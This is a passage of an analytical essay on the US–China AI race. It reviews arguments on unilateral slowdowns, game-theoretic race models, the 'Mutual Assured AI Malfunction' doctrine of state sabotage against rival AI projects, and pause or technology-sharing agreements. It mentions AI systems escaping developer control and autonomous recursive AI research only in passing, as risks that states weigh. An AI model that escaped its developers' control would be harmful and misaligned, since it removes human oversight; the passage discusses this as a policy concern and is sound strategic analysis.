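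Because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power used for the last one, a company can give up a large share of its chips and lose relatively little of its lead. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, American companies that halved their computing power would lose a little over three months of their 13-month lead.

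American companies could also keep building at full speed but hold each new model for an extra six months of testing before release. Chinese companies would then have to wait six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap between the two might hardly change. The delay would better protect the public from faulty products, but it would not slow the growth of capability or do much about an AI system that escaped control inside the company that built it.

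These estimates suggest that a unilateral slowdown is more feasible than many people assume, although evidence on distillation is scarce. But the measured lead is only about seven months, or nine with ChinaTalk's adjustment, while Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Even if China gained nothing from following American companies, it would be only 13 or 14 months behind. The United States could probably delay briefly on its own without losing its lead, but a two-year delay would require China to slow down too, either by agreement or because it had less to copy.

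### Kreps's case for speed

Sarah Kreps fears a long period of doubt before AGI, which is a different reason to move quickly. States that cannot tell a defensive system from an offensive one will assume the worst and respond to it. She compares this with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

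Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If uncertainty carried a 3 per cent risk of war each year, the risk over 30 years would be about 60 per cent. Shortening the period to ten years would reduce it to about 26 per cent. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why someone worried about a long period of uncertainty might want to shorten it.

She also expects AGI to help governments avoid mistakes. It could forecast the economic effects of sanctions, or estimate how a rival would interpret a blockade. Governments and companies would build their own forecasting systems but could agree on common ways to test them and report the results. If two rivals then received similar warnings about where a crisis was heading, each would be less likely to misread the other.

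Kreps's proposal requires moderate openness. Governments could keep their code and data secret, but they would have to let others see how well their systems performed and how much computing power they used. Kreps admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret could be at a disadvantage. She suggests that states start with small steps they can check, such as tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use.

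Hurrying could raise the risk in each year. In the example above, if it tripled the yearly risk to 9 per cent, ten fast years would be about as dangerous as thirty slow ones. If AGI is much closer than Kreps assumes, the period of uncertainty is already shorter, so hurrying has less of it to remove, and each month of testing lost to haste matters more.

Kreps's argument also gives little support to a government that wants to protect its lead through secrecy. She welcomes the Trump administration's support for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because outsiders can examine them. But these models also help the rivals of a government trying to stay ahead.

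### How the lead looks from Beijing

Chinese officials and state media treated Amodei's essay as a plan to hold China back. KNBA reports that the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook" and that the foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety could look like if the United States wants China's help while restricting China's access to computing power.

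Beijing could believe Amodei is sincere and still be alarmed, because the commitment problem applies even to a sincere American promise. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might launch a preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

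Restrictions could also weaken one of the reasons for peace. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul argues that China's dependence on foreign trade makes an invasion of Taiwan more costly for its leaders, and that they would have less to lose if their economy were independent of America's. He still wants the United States to keep China from acquiring technology that threatens American security, but to continue trading in most other things.

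Supporters of a lead can reply that China is investing heavily in AI whatever the United States does, so giving up the lead would not end the competition. Even Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to deter an attack. But a country can deter an attack without being able to dominate its rival, so deterrence requires much less than a lead "as large as possible".

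### An uncertain lead and an unenforceable promise

A state also has to know it is ahead before it can safely slow down. KNBA notes that by some measures Chinese models are as capable as American ones. If American officials thought their lead could be anything from 3 to 15 months, a cautious government would feel able to slow down for only three. It could try to widen the lead until even the lowest estimate was comfortable, but that would give Beijing more to fear.

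Nobody could force the leader to use its lead for safety either. An American company a year ahead of China might still cut testing to stay ahead of an American competitor only a month behind, and the national lead would go unused. Amodei's second step, an agreement among companies in democracies, is meant to prevent this. He admits that some forms of coordination face legal obstacles and would need government support. Trump has shown little sign of giving that support.

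If a company gave outside evaluators the access Amodei proposes, they could at least expose broken promises by reporting that it had skipped a test or ignored a bad result. They could not make the company stop, and China might not trust evaluators chosen by American companies. The United States could also use up its whole lead on a delay and still be unable to control its most powerful systems. Its rival would then have caught up, and it would face the same problem with no lead left for another delay.

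### When a larger lead raises the risk

Nearly everyone in this debate assumes that a larger lead would make the leader more careful. In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a larger lead can also make the laggard more reckless. In their model, two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. Both states know both levels.

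In each period a state can wait or use any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. A more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that knows more than it needs for a given version can use it more safely, and at level 3 it can use the technology without risk. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity, which is below 1. These are the payoffs of the 2013 model with 1 subtracted from each.

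A simplified, single-turn example shows why a laggard might gamble by using a crude system. Suppose the system has a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that otherwise the leader wins. For the laggard, winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1, and losing to the leader is worth minus its level of enmity. If enmity is 0.8, waiting and losing is worth −0.8 and gambling is worth −0.2 − (0.5 × 0.8) = −0.6, so the laggard gambles. If enmity is 0.3, waiting is worth −0.3 and gambling −0.35, so it waits.

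The laggard must also have a reasonable chance of winning to keep racing. With enmity at 0.8 and the same 20 per cent risk of disaster, it would give up once that chance fell below 5 per cent. But catching up with the leader would reduce the danger, because the laggard would then understand the technology better and could use an equally capable version much more safely.

Stafford and colleagues compare a race between a state at level 2 and one at level 1 with a race between two states at level 2. The result depends on enmity multiplied by 1 − σ₁, where 1 − σ₁ is the chance that an attempt with the weaker technology ends the race, by winning or by causing a disaster. In the table, δ₁ is the risk of disaster when a state uses a version one level below its knowledge, and τ is a threshold above 2δ₁.

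| Value of e(1 − σ₁) | What the states do | Which race is safer |
|---|---|---|
| 2δ₁ or less | Both wait until one has mastered the technology | Neither carries any risk |
| Between 2δ₁ and τ | The laggard waits, but both act if they draw level | The race with a gap |
| Above τ | The laggard gambles, but would be more careful if level | The level race |

This result holds when using a version one level below a state's knowledge is fairly safe, using the most powerful version carries a moderate risk, and knowledge advances either slowly or quickly enough. The leader can also add to the danger. If it expects the laggard to gamble, it may take more risk itself to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

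The result differs in the 2013 model because only the winner's system can cause a disaster. A laggard matters only because it might overtake the leader, and a larger gap makes that harder. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the laggard can act before the leader has won, and its failure can harm everyone. States can also wait to learn more, which gives two evenly matched rivals a reason to be patient that a desperate laggard lacks.

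A policy of widening the lead is risky while the lead is moderate. A rival with almost no chance will give up, and a level rival may be patient, but a hostile rival that is behind and still capable has a reason to gamble. The United States and China may be in roughly that position now. Supporters of chip controls could answer that tighter controls would weaken the AI systems China can deploy until gambling is no longer worthwhile. But the controls would have to do this despite distillation and theft, and the danger could be greater until they succeeded.

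The result matters most if an inferior system could still win a decisive advantage. Today a Chinese company gains no decisive advantage by releasing a model several months behind the best American one. The danger would be greater if a rushed military system could disable a rival's defences, or if a state that was behind believed its system could.

The model also suggests that using a lead for safety research could sometimes increase the danger. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states use the most powerful version they can whenever its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent. When the risk is above about 20 per cent, the safest equilibrium is for both to wait while one is ahead, and to use a less powerful version if they draw level. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because both states would then use the most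 powerful version. Large enough improvements would reduce the danger.

Lower enmity never increases the risk in the cases Stafford and colleagues examine. They suggest that other countries might sometimes make a race safer by helping the laggard catch up or the leader pull further ahead. But they warn against treating this as a general rule, and think it may work better to build trust between the rivals or give both reasons not to deploy the most dangerous systems.

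## The view that the threat of sabotage will hold states back

A state that is losing the race could give up or gamble on a crude system of its own, but it could also sabotage the leader's project. Some writers think this threat could keep the peace, because a government that expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance has little to gain from making one.

### How sabotage would deter

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that rival states have reason to stop a bid for AI dominance whether they expect the developer to succeed or fail. If the developer keeps control of its superintelligence, it can dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the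 AI endangers every country, including those that took no part in the race.

The step they fear most is an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) define in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, as fully autonomous AI research, unlike today's research, which people do with AI's help. Two of those critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two countries are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a fleet of AI researchers working at machine speed could turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close.

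They also think sabotage is feasible. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only with time and money it would rather spend on developing AI.

A worried state would begin by spying and could then escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and, finally, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder responses gives the target state a chance to back down and shows how seriously the attacker takes the matter.

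The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first. But MAIM threatens to stop a project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say it therefore works even if the victim never learns who sabotaged the project. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call this "preemption", although it is preventive by the definitions used earlier.

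Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM already describes the situation between AI powers, but that governments must work to make it stable. They say states should explain to each other how they would escalate and talk regularly about what they would not tolerate. States should also build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and learn to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as preparation for a dash to decisive capability. In time, inspections and other verification could supplement spying. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off the worst dangers for some years, until states can move to something more stable.

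Deterrence of this kind works only if a state knows which act would bring a response and its rival can detect that act in time. The response must be strong enough to outweigh what the state stands to gain, and the state must believe it will come. A state that complies also needs some assurance that its rivals won't attack it anyway. David Abecassis examines most of these requirements in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as his own view. He agrees that states will act if a rival is building superintelligence, but doubts that MAIM as proposed would hold states back.

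### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja would set the threshold for disruption at recursion. They think disruption is clearly justified if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state is designing the next generation of AI without people. Abecassis replies that this is about as late as anyone could react. An AI that writes software on its own is acceptable under MAIM, yet it might need little more capability to build a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. If recursion took days or weeks, a rival might not identify it before it was over. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it takes months to years.

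A state could also approach the line so gradually that no single step seems to justify an attack, a tactic known as "salami slicing". Amodei observes that AI systems increasingly help build their successors. This is the early part of such a process, and it has been under way for some time without anyone attacking a data centre over it. A developer can also get closer to recursion without aiming at it, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. A foreign government would have to judge this progress from a distance. Abecassis adds that even developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and that they can improve it considerably after training.

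The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. It warns that these phases may blur together if AGI's arrival is neither sudden nor observable. MAIM depends on a state recognising that its rival is on the cusp of AGI before the rival has it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives another example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia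 would probably be bolder if it knew that no country would do so.

Both examples show that vague threats can deter. But when a power grid fails or a jet crosses a border, the victim knows that something has happened and only has to decide whether it is serious enough to warrant a response. With recursion, a government might not know that anything had happened.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, when a state makes advanced chips or gathers large amounts of computing power in data centres. A rival could see these activities more easily and would have longer to respond. But such a line would hold back useful AI along with the dangerous kind, which Hendrycks and colleagues hoped to avoid by letting ordinary development continue. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that, if recursion proves too late a line, inspections could help states commit to earlier ones.

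### False alarms and missed warnings

Even a clear line deters only if states can tell when somebody crosses it. This is Jason Ross Arnold's main criticism in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He thinks states would focus too much on chips and data centres and miss better algorithms, which can matter as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose performance at relatively low cost surprised American officials and developers in January 2025. Progress could also come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and in many laboratories at once.

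Arnold describes two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might overlook a new model design and fail to act until it is too late. Trying harder to avoid one mistake usually makes the other more likely.

False alarms could be common even if intelligence were good. If 50 out of 1,000 suspicious projects were real bids for dominance, and a spy agency flagged 90 per cent of these but also 10 per cent of the harmless ones, it would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects. About two thirds of its alarms would be false. If it flagged only 1 per cent of the harmless projects, more than four fifths of its alarms would be right. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever real bids are rare.

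A government might attack despite such odds if it thought waiting could mean permanent subjection. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked as soon as it looks close to superintelligence, and so plans to attack first. Each would also have reason to hide its progress, even through disinformation, because looking weak would protect it from sabotage. MAIM also depends on spying, and an agent who can watch a rival's project closely can probably steal from it too.

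Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular. States would threaten to attack projects that cross the line, but they need inspections to know which projects have crossed it. A state could instead threaten harmless AI projects or assets outside AI until its rival let inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

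Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence is dangerous when states cannot see each other's progress clearly, with or without MAIM. A frightened state may attack on bad information even without a doctrine of deterrence, and states that talk about their fears are less likely to misread each other. This fairly answers critics who blame MAIM for the danger, but it does not show that states would see each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. Preparing to sabotage on warning could also make a false alarm more dangerous.

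### Whether sabotage would do enough

A successful attack might only cause a delay. Abecassis points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI hardware is more varied and has many owners, so he expects an attack on it to slow a programme without ending it. In the war games he had seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both carried on more slowly. He had never seen sabotage halt AI development, though he admits that the sample is limited.

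A delay could still be enough to prevent dominance. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, so a six-month setback would remove most of the American lead. China would not need to destroy the American programme as long as it could keep level with it. But if the delay put China ahead, the United States would have the same reason to attack the Chinese programme. Both states would then keep racing and use sabotage to avoid falling behind.

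*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), raises a further difficulty, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the threat gives a determined state little reason to stop.

Suppose a state values dominance at 100, building the system costs it 10, and giving up is worth 0. If sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project, trying is still worth 20 − 10 = 10, so the state tries. Sabotage would have to work more than 90 per cent of the time to deter it. If the attacker also threatened wider damage worth 25 whenever sabotage succeeded, trying would be worth 10 − 20 = −10, and the state would stop. Abecassis expects MAIM to need wider threats of this kind. He worries about them because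 deterrence by punishment is usually more likely to escalate than deterrence that makes an attempt fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics hold the threat of sabotage to too high a standard. Even a state determined to build superintelligence would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. It might also choose safer methods if its rivals reserved their worst threats for recursion. And if it ignored warnings and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know that its intentions were hostile.

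In the example, spending another 15 on protection would make trying worth −5 if sabotage still succeeded 80 per cent of the time, so protection would be worth buying only if it made sabotage less likely to succeed. If protection cut that rate to 60 per cent, trying would be worth 40 − 25 = 15, more than before. MAIM is therefore most persuasive while AI projects remain easy to damage. Delaney thinks they are for now, because computing power is concentrated in a few places. He also notes that an attacker might make its target distrust its own models by claiming to have tampered with them, which would matter if the target planned to use them in its armed forces. But a developer could eventually move to protected underground sites or spread its training over many locations.

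### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Spying and cyberattacks are already routine between the great powers. A missile strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be a more serious step, and the target may assume that nobody would dare. Delaney notes that China has a history of issuing "final warnings" and not acting on them, so American leaders might mistake a serious warning for a bluff. Escalating gradually could convince them, because a state that has already carried out smaller attacks looks readier to carry out larger ones, but each attack could also bring retaliation.

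Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description instead fits seeking total dominance, and that sabotage would be a form of self-defence. They accept that most people do not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. But mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect opinions to change as officials come to understand what superintelligence could do.

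Opinion may shift as predicted, but a crisis could come first. Today an American president would probably see a strike on an American data centre as an attack on the country, whatever reason China gave. AI infrastructure is also closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, so the strike could do more damage than the attacker intended.

Fear for survival makes the threat of sabotage more believable, because a government that expects subjugation may accept terrible risks to avoid it. The same fear can also make the target refuse to stop. If American leaders believe that China will dominate the world unless the United States gets there first, stopping will look as dangerous to them as losing does to China. MAIM is most likely to work when one side is defending its survival and the other is pursuing a prize it can do without. Delaney thinks the United States may be close to the second position,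 since dominance over China is not a priority for the American public and avoiding a nuclear war would be.

### What a state gets for complying

A threat also has to leave the target something to gain by obeying. In the earlier example, restraint was worth 0. If both sides could hold back and share the benefits of slower progress, restraint might be worth 20, and a state that expected only 10 from racing would choose it. But if it held back while its rival carried on, it would get 0 or less.

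Delaney expects a China worried enough to sabotage American AI to be willing to limit its own as well. If it attacked American projects while its own continued at full speed, the United States would probably escalate. Each side would therefore need some way to confirm the other's restraint, or it would feel pressure to abandon restraint first.

The leader could also offer reassurance. The United States, for example, might promise never to seek a decisive advantage, or never to use one to overthrow the Chinese government. Delaney doubts that such a promise would bind the United States once it had the advantage, which is the commitment problem again. As a partial remedy, he suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule, but he doubts that Washington would accept this constraint.

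Ordinary AI development also makes deterrence harder, because a suspicious rival can treat a better programming model as a step towards recursive self-improvement. If states routinely sabotage each other's projects, as in the war games Abecassis describes, a state that complies may suffer much the same damage as one that does not, which would leave it little reason to comply.

### Would a threatened state attack?

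Delaney divides the prediction behind MAIM into three steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state that might attack. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American ASI to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage would set American AI back by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three steps hold.

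The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China's attacks do serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. For every three cases in which sabotage restrained the leader, there would be two in which it led to a confrontation without restraining the leader. The confrontation need not become a nuclear war, and the numbers are one researcher's judgement. On these figures, though, MAIM could have a real effect on world politics and still be dangerous to rely on.

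China might never attack. Delaney notes that influential people there seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so American success could take China by surprise. China might also see no need to attack if it expects to copy or steal American advances quickly enough to keep up. Better American security would weaken that expectation, which is why Katzke and Futerman think security makes an attack more likely. Russia has less hope of keeping up. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme might prefer outright preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models.

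Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis all question whether governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology, and cyber forces already prepare to disrupt it, as part of their normal work. This makes the lower rungs of the escalation ladder quite plausible, but it is weaker evidence for the higher ones, where a political leader has to order an attack. Abecassis asks why, if the logic is so strong, nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI, apart from export controls. Governments may not yet think any rival is close enough, or sabotage may have happened without the public knowing.

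Whether MAIM would be desirable is a separate question. Delaney compares a shared future after a long joint slowdown with one in which the United States wins a race alone. Suppose an American values the shared future at 70, the American-led one at 100, and both loss of control and nuclear war at 0. If the slowdown raises the chance of controlling superintelligence from 50 to 80 per cent, the slowdown is worth 56 and the race 50. But if the slowdown also carries a risk of nuclear war above about 11 per cent, the race is better. Someone who thinks controlling superintelligence is almost hopeless without a long pause would accept a greater risk of war, and someone who fears a nuclear winter would accept less.

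### A model in which both sides sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Philip Root (2026), uses game theory to study how the United States and China might behave. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both to adopt a policy of sabotage. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma table, this would mean replacing "race" with "sabotage".

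Sabotage does happen in Root's model, whereas under MAIM the threat of sabotage is supposed to make it unnecessary. For the threat to deter, a state must hold back when its rival behaves well, and it cannot do this in a game where states choose only once and at the same time. Repeating the game removes this obstacle, but Root finds that the rivalry gets worse. It also gets worse when the model includes preemptive strikes or "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough.

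His results are more hopeful when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI to others, and AI that does not do what its developers intend. These risks can create conditions for cooperation on keeping AI from spreading. If exploiting a cooperative rival also created shared dangers that reduced a state's payoff by 2, the payoff from exploitation in the earlier prisoner's dilemma would fall from 4 to 2. Mutual cooperation, with a payoff of 3, would then be better, and the game would become a stag hunt. On this account, states hold back mainly because they fear the technology, and sabotage alone is not enough to restrain them.

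### The American debate over China's bomb

In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme to stop it from producing a weapon. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) documents this from declassified records. President Kennedy feared what China might do with nuclear weapons. In July 1963 he asked his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied air strikes and covert raids.

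Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against an attack. He expected a Chinese bomb to change the military balance very little, because the United States would remain much stronger and China would have strong reasons to be careful. He also argued that an attack might miss some of the facilities and that China could rebuild the rest. On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They agreed to reconsider striking the nuclear sites if war with China broke out for another reason. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

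The test also revealed that American analysts had misjudged how China was making its bomb. They had expected a plutonium bomb, but the debris showed that China had used enriched uranium. They knew where to look for a test, but they could not have been sure that a strike would hit the right plants.

Some of these reasons for restraint would also apply to AI. An attack could still bring a wider war, miss important sites or win only a delay. The likely target would also be far more dangerous than China in 1964, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But Robert Johnson's main argument was that the United States could live with a Chinese bomb, and a government that believed a rival was about to gain permanent dominance could not reach the same conclusion. The case is therefore better evidence of how states respond to a serious but bearable loss of advantage than of how they would respond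 to the extreme loss that MAIM assumes.

The advisers made an exception for a war that had already begun, and Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem much less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, find that a state's estimate of how long its rival needs to complete a bomb helps predict preventive war. The worried state has time to wait or negotiate if the bomb is far off, but not if it is nearly finished. Even then, the state may not attack. American officials knew a Chinese test was coming and still held back. With AI, the estimate could be very unstable. A single intelligence report about a new training method might cut it from five years to six months, and leaders would have little time to find out whether the report was right.

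### Protection or exposure

Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, accepts that great powers facing subjugation have sometimes launched preventive wars. But in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he doubts that the threat of sabotage is credible and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the idea of resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could get through the transition to AGI whoever reached it first. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

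MAIM and an American race call for nearly opposite treatment of AI projects, because a threat of sabotage works only while the projects remain vulnerable to it. Delaney says supporters of MAIM could put data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Supporters of an American race could fortify data centres, spread training across many sites and promise severe retaliation for any attack. A government that tried to do some of each might leave its projects too exposed to be safe from attack but too well protected for a rival to feel secure.

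Fortifying a leading AI project also takes time, and a rival that relied on being able to sabotage the project would see that it was losing that ability. It might attack before the work was finished, for the same reason that a declining state fights before its rival grows strong. Protecting a power grid or a nuclear force is less provocative, because it makes a country harder to dominate without protecting that country's own attempt to dominate others.

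## The view that states can agree limits and check them

A state that agreed to limit its most dangerous AI projects would give its rivals less reason to sabotage those projects. People who favour such agreements claim that a limit can serve each state's own interest, and that each state can learn enough about the others to trust that they are keeping to it. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, two governments might both want a limit but have no way to check it.

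### When a pause serves both sides

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* examines when two self-interested states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence. Each can pause or race. A state that pauses makes its system completely safe. A state that races has a better chance of finishing first, but if it finishes first, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe for both. The paper bases that figure on surveys of AI researchers.

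A safe victory is worth 1 to a state, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing if W is 1 but still gets 0.3 if W is 0.7, perhaps because some of the benefits spread. Each state loses C in a catastrophe, and C can be larger than 1. In the 2013 race model, by contrast, a disaster was never worse than total defeat.

Luck also affects who wins, and σ (technological uncertainty) measures how much. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

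C ≥ W(1 − exp(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

Here P is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, s is the safety level of a racing state (0.85), and B = (1 − s)/σ measures how much racing helps. If its rival races, the state still does best to pause when

C ≥ sW(exp(B) − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if C is below the lower threshold and pause if it is above the upper one. In between, each prefers to do whatever the other does, as in the stag hunt. The table gives the thresholds for evenly matched states under other assumptions.

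| Winner's advantage (W) | Technological uncertainty (σ) | A joint pause becomes stable at C of | Pausing becomes best whatever the rival does at C of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A smaller prize makes a pause easier, and so does more luck.

Verification matters most between the two thresholds. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state that estimates C at 2 should pause only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival will pause. The required confidence falls to 48 per cent if the state estimates C at 3, and to 20 per cent if it estimates C at 5. Governments that greatly fear losing control of AI could therefore accept much weaker checks than governments that are only slightly worried.

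A gap between the states can make a joint pause easier or harder to keep. If one state leads by 0.2, it will pause regardless of what its rival does once C reaches about 1.4, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard will race even against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6. At C = 2, a gap of 0.2 therefore prevents a joint pause that two level states could keep if they trusted each other. At C = 5, the same gap makes a joint pause easier, because the leader will pause regardless and the laggard's best reply is to pause too.

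Agreement depends on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be, and the paper argues that this fear is growing. It cites polling in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. It also cites the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then created. This is thin evidence about the leaders who would have to agree today. The polling covers Americans, not Chinese leaders, and in January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety, which the paper also cites.

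The model's "moratorium" also only delays superintelligence. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, even when both pause, so one of them still builds it, though more safely. With W = 1, the loser gets nothing. A government might accept a delay for safety research but still refuse to let its rival win afterwards. A longer ban would prevent that, but the states would have to keep checking on each other for as long as it lasted.

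### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out

A leader could also offer its rival money or technology to stay out of the race, and Stafford and Trager (2022) argue in *The IAEA Solution* that technology may be the better offer. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

In the model, two states can do research in each period. Research costs money and may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be the one that brings "transformative AI", which benefits the first state to reach it and hurts the other from then on.

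Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between the two stays the same. The laggard gets technology that the leader has already tested, without paying for research, and both states suffer fewer accidents. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the race resumes.

Paying the laggard can fail in cases where sharing technology with it would work. If the leader only sent money, the gap would widen until the laggard was too far behind to threaten anyone, and the leader could stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and start racing earlier, so the leader might never agree to pay. *The IAEA Solution* calls the pact "self-enforcing" because shared technology keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to remain credible.

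The bargain sometimes works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the leader must be exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. With a gap of three or more, the leader isn't worried enough to share. When they reduced the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1, no gap worked, because the leader had less to fear from a race.

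They also tested what happens when one side cannot monitor the other. In one version the laggard can do research secretly, but it cannot openly use the results, and an accident would expose it. Cheating still isn't worthwhile under some conditions, for example if transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are very damaging. In another version the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares something on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but the bargain may collapse if the leader has a run of bad luck and nothing new to share. In each version only one side is unable to monitor the other, so the results do not show that two states could keep the bargain if neither could monitor the other.

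Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as their historical case. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a treaty that would let five states keep theirs, and many joined only after negotiators added a promise of help with civilian nuclear technology. Today only nine states have nuclear weapons, although around 40 could build them. It is unclear how much the promised help explains this gap. Some studies find that civilian assistance makes a country more likely to seek a bomb, and the historian Swango denies that the United States saw the treaty as a trade.

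For the United States and China, the main difficulty is that the laggard must let the leader reach transformative AI first, at which point the leader stops sharing its technology. If the breakthrough brought a decisive strategic advantage, China, as the laggard, would be accepting permanent inferiority in return for a supply of older technology. The bargain looks more promising if the laggard could tolerate the result, or if it covered only a few especially dangerous kinds of AI and left both states free to develop the rest.

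### Counting the chips

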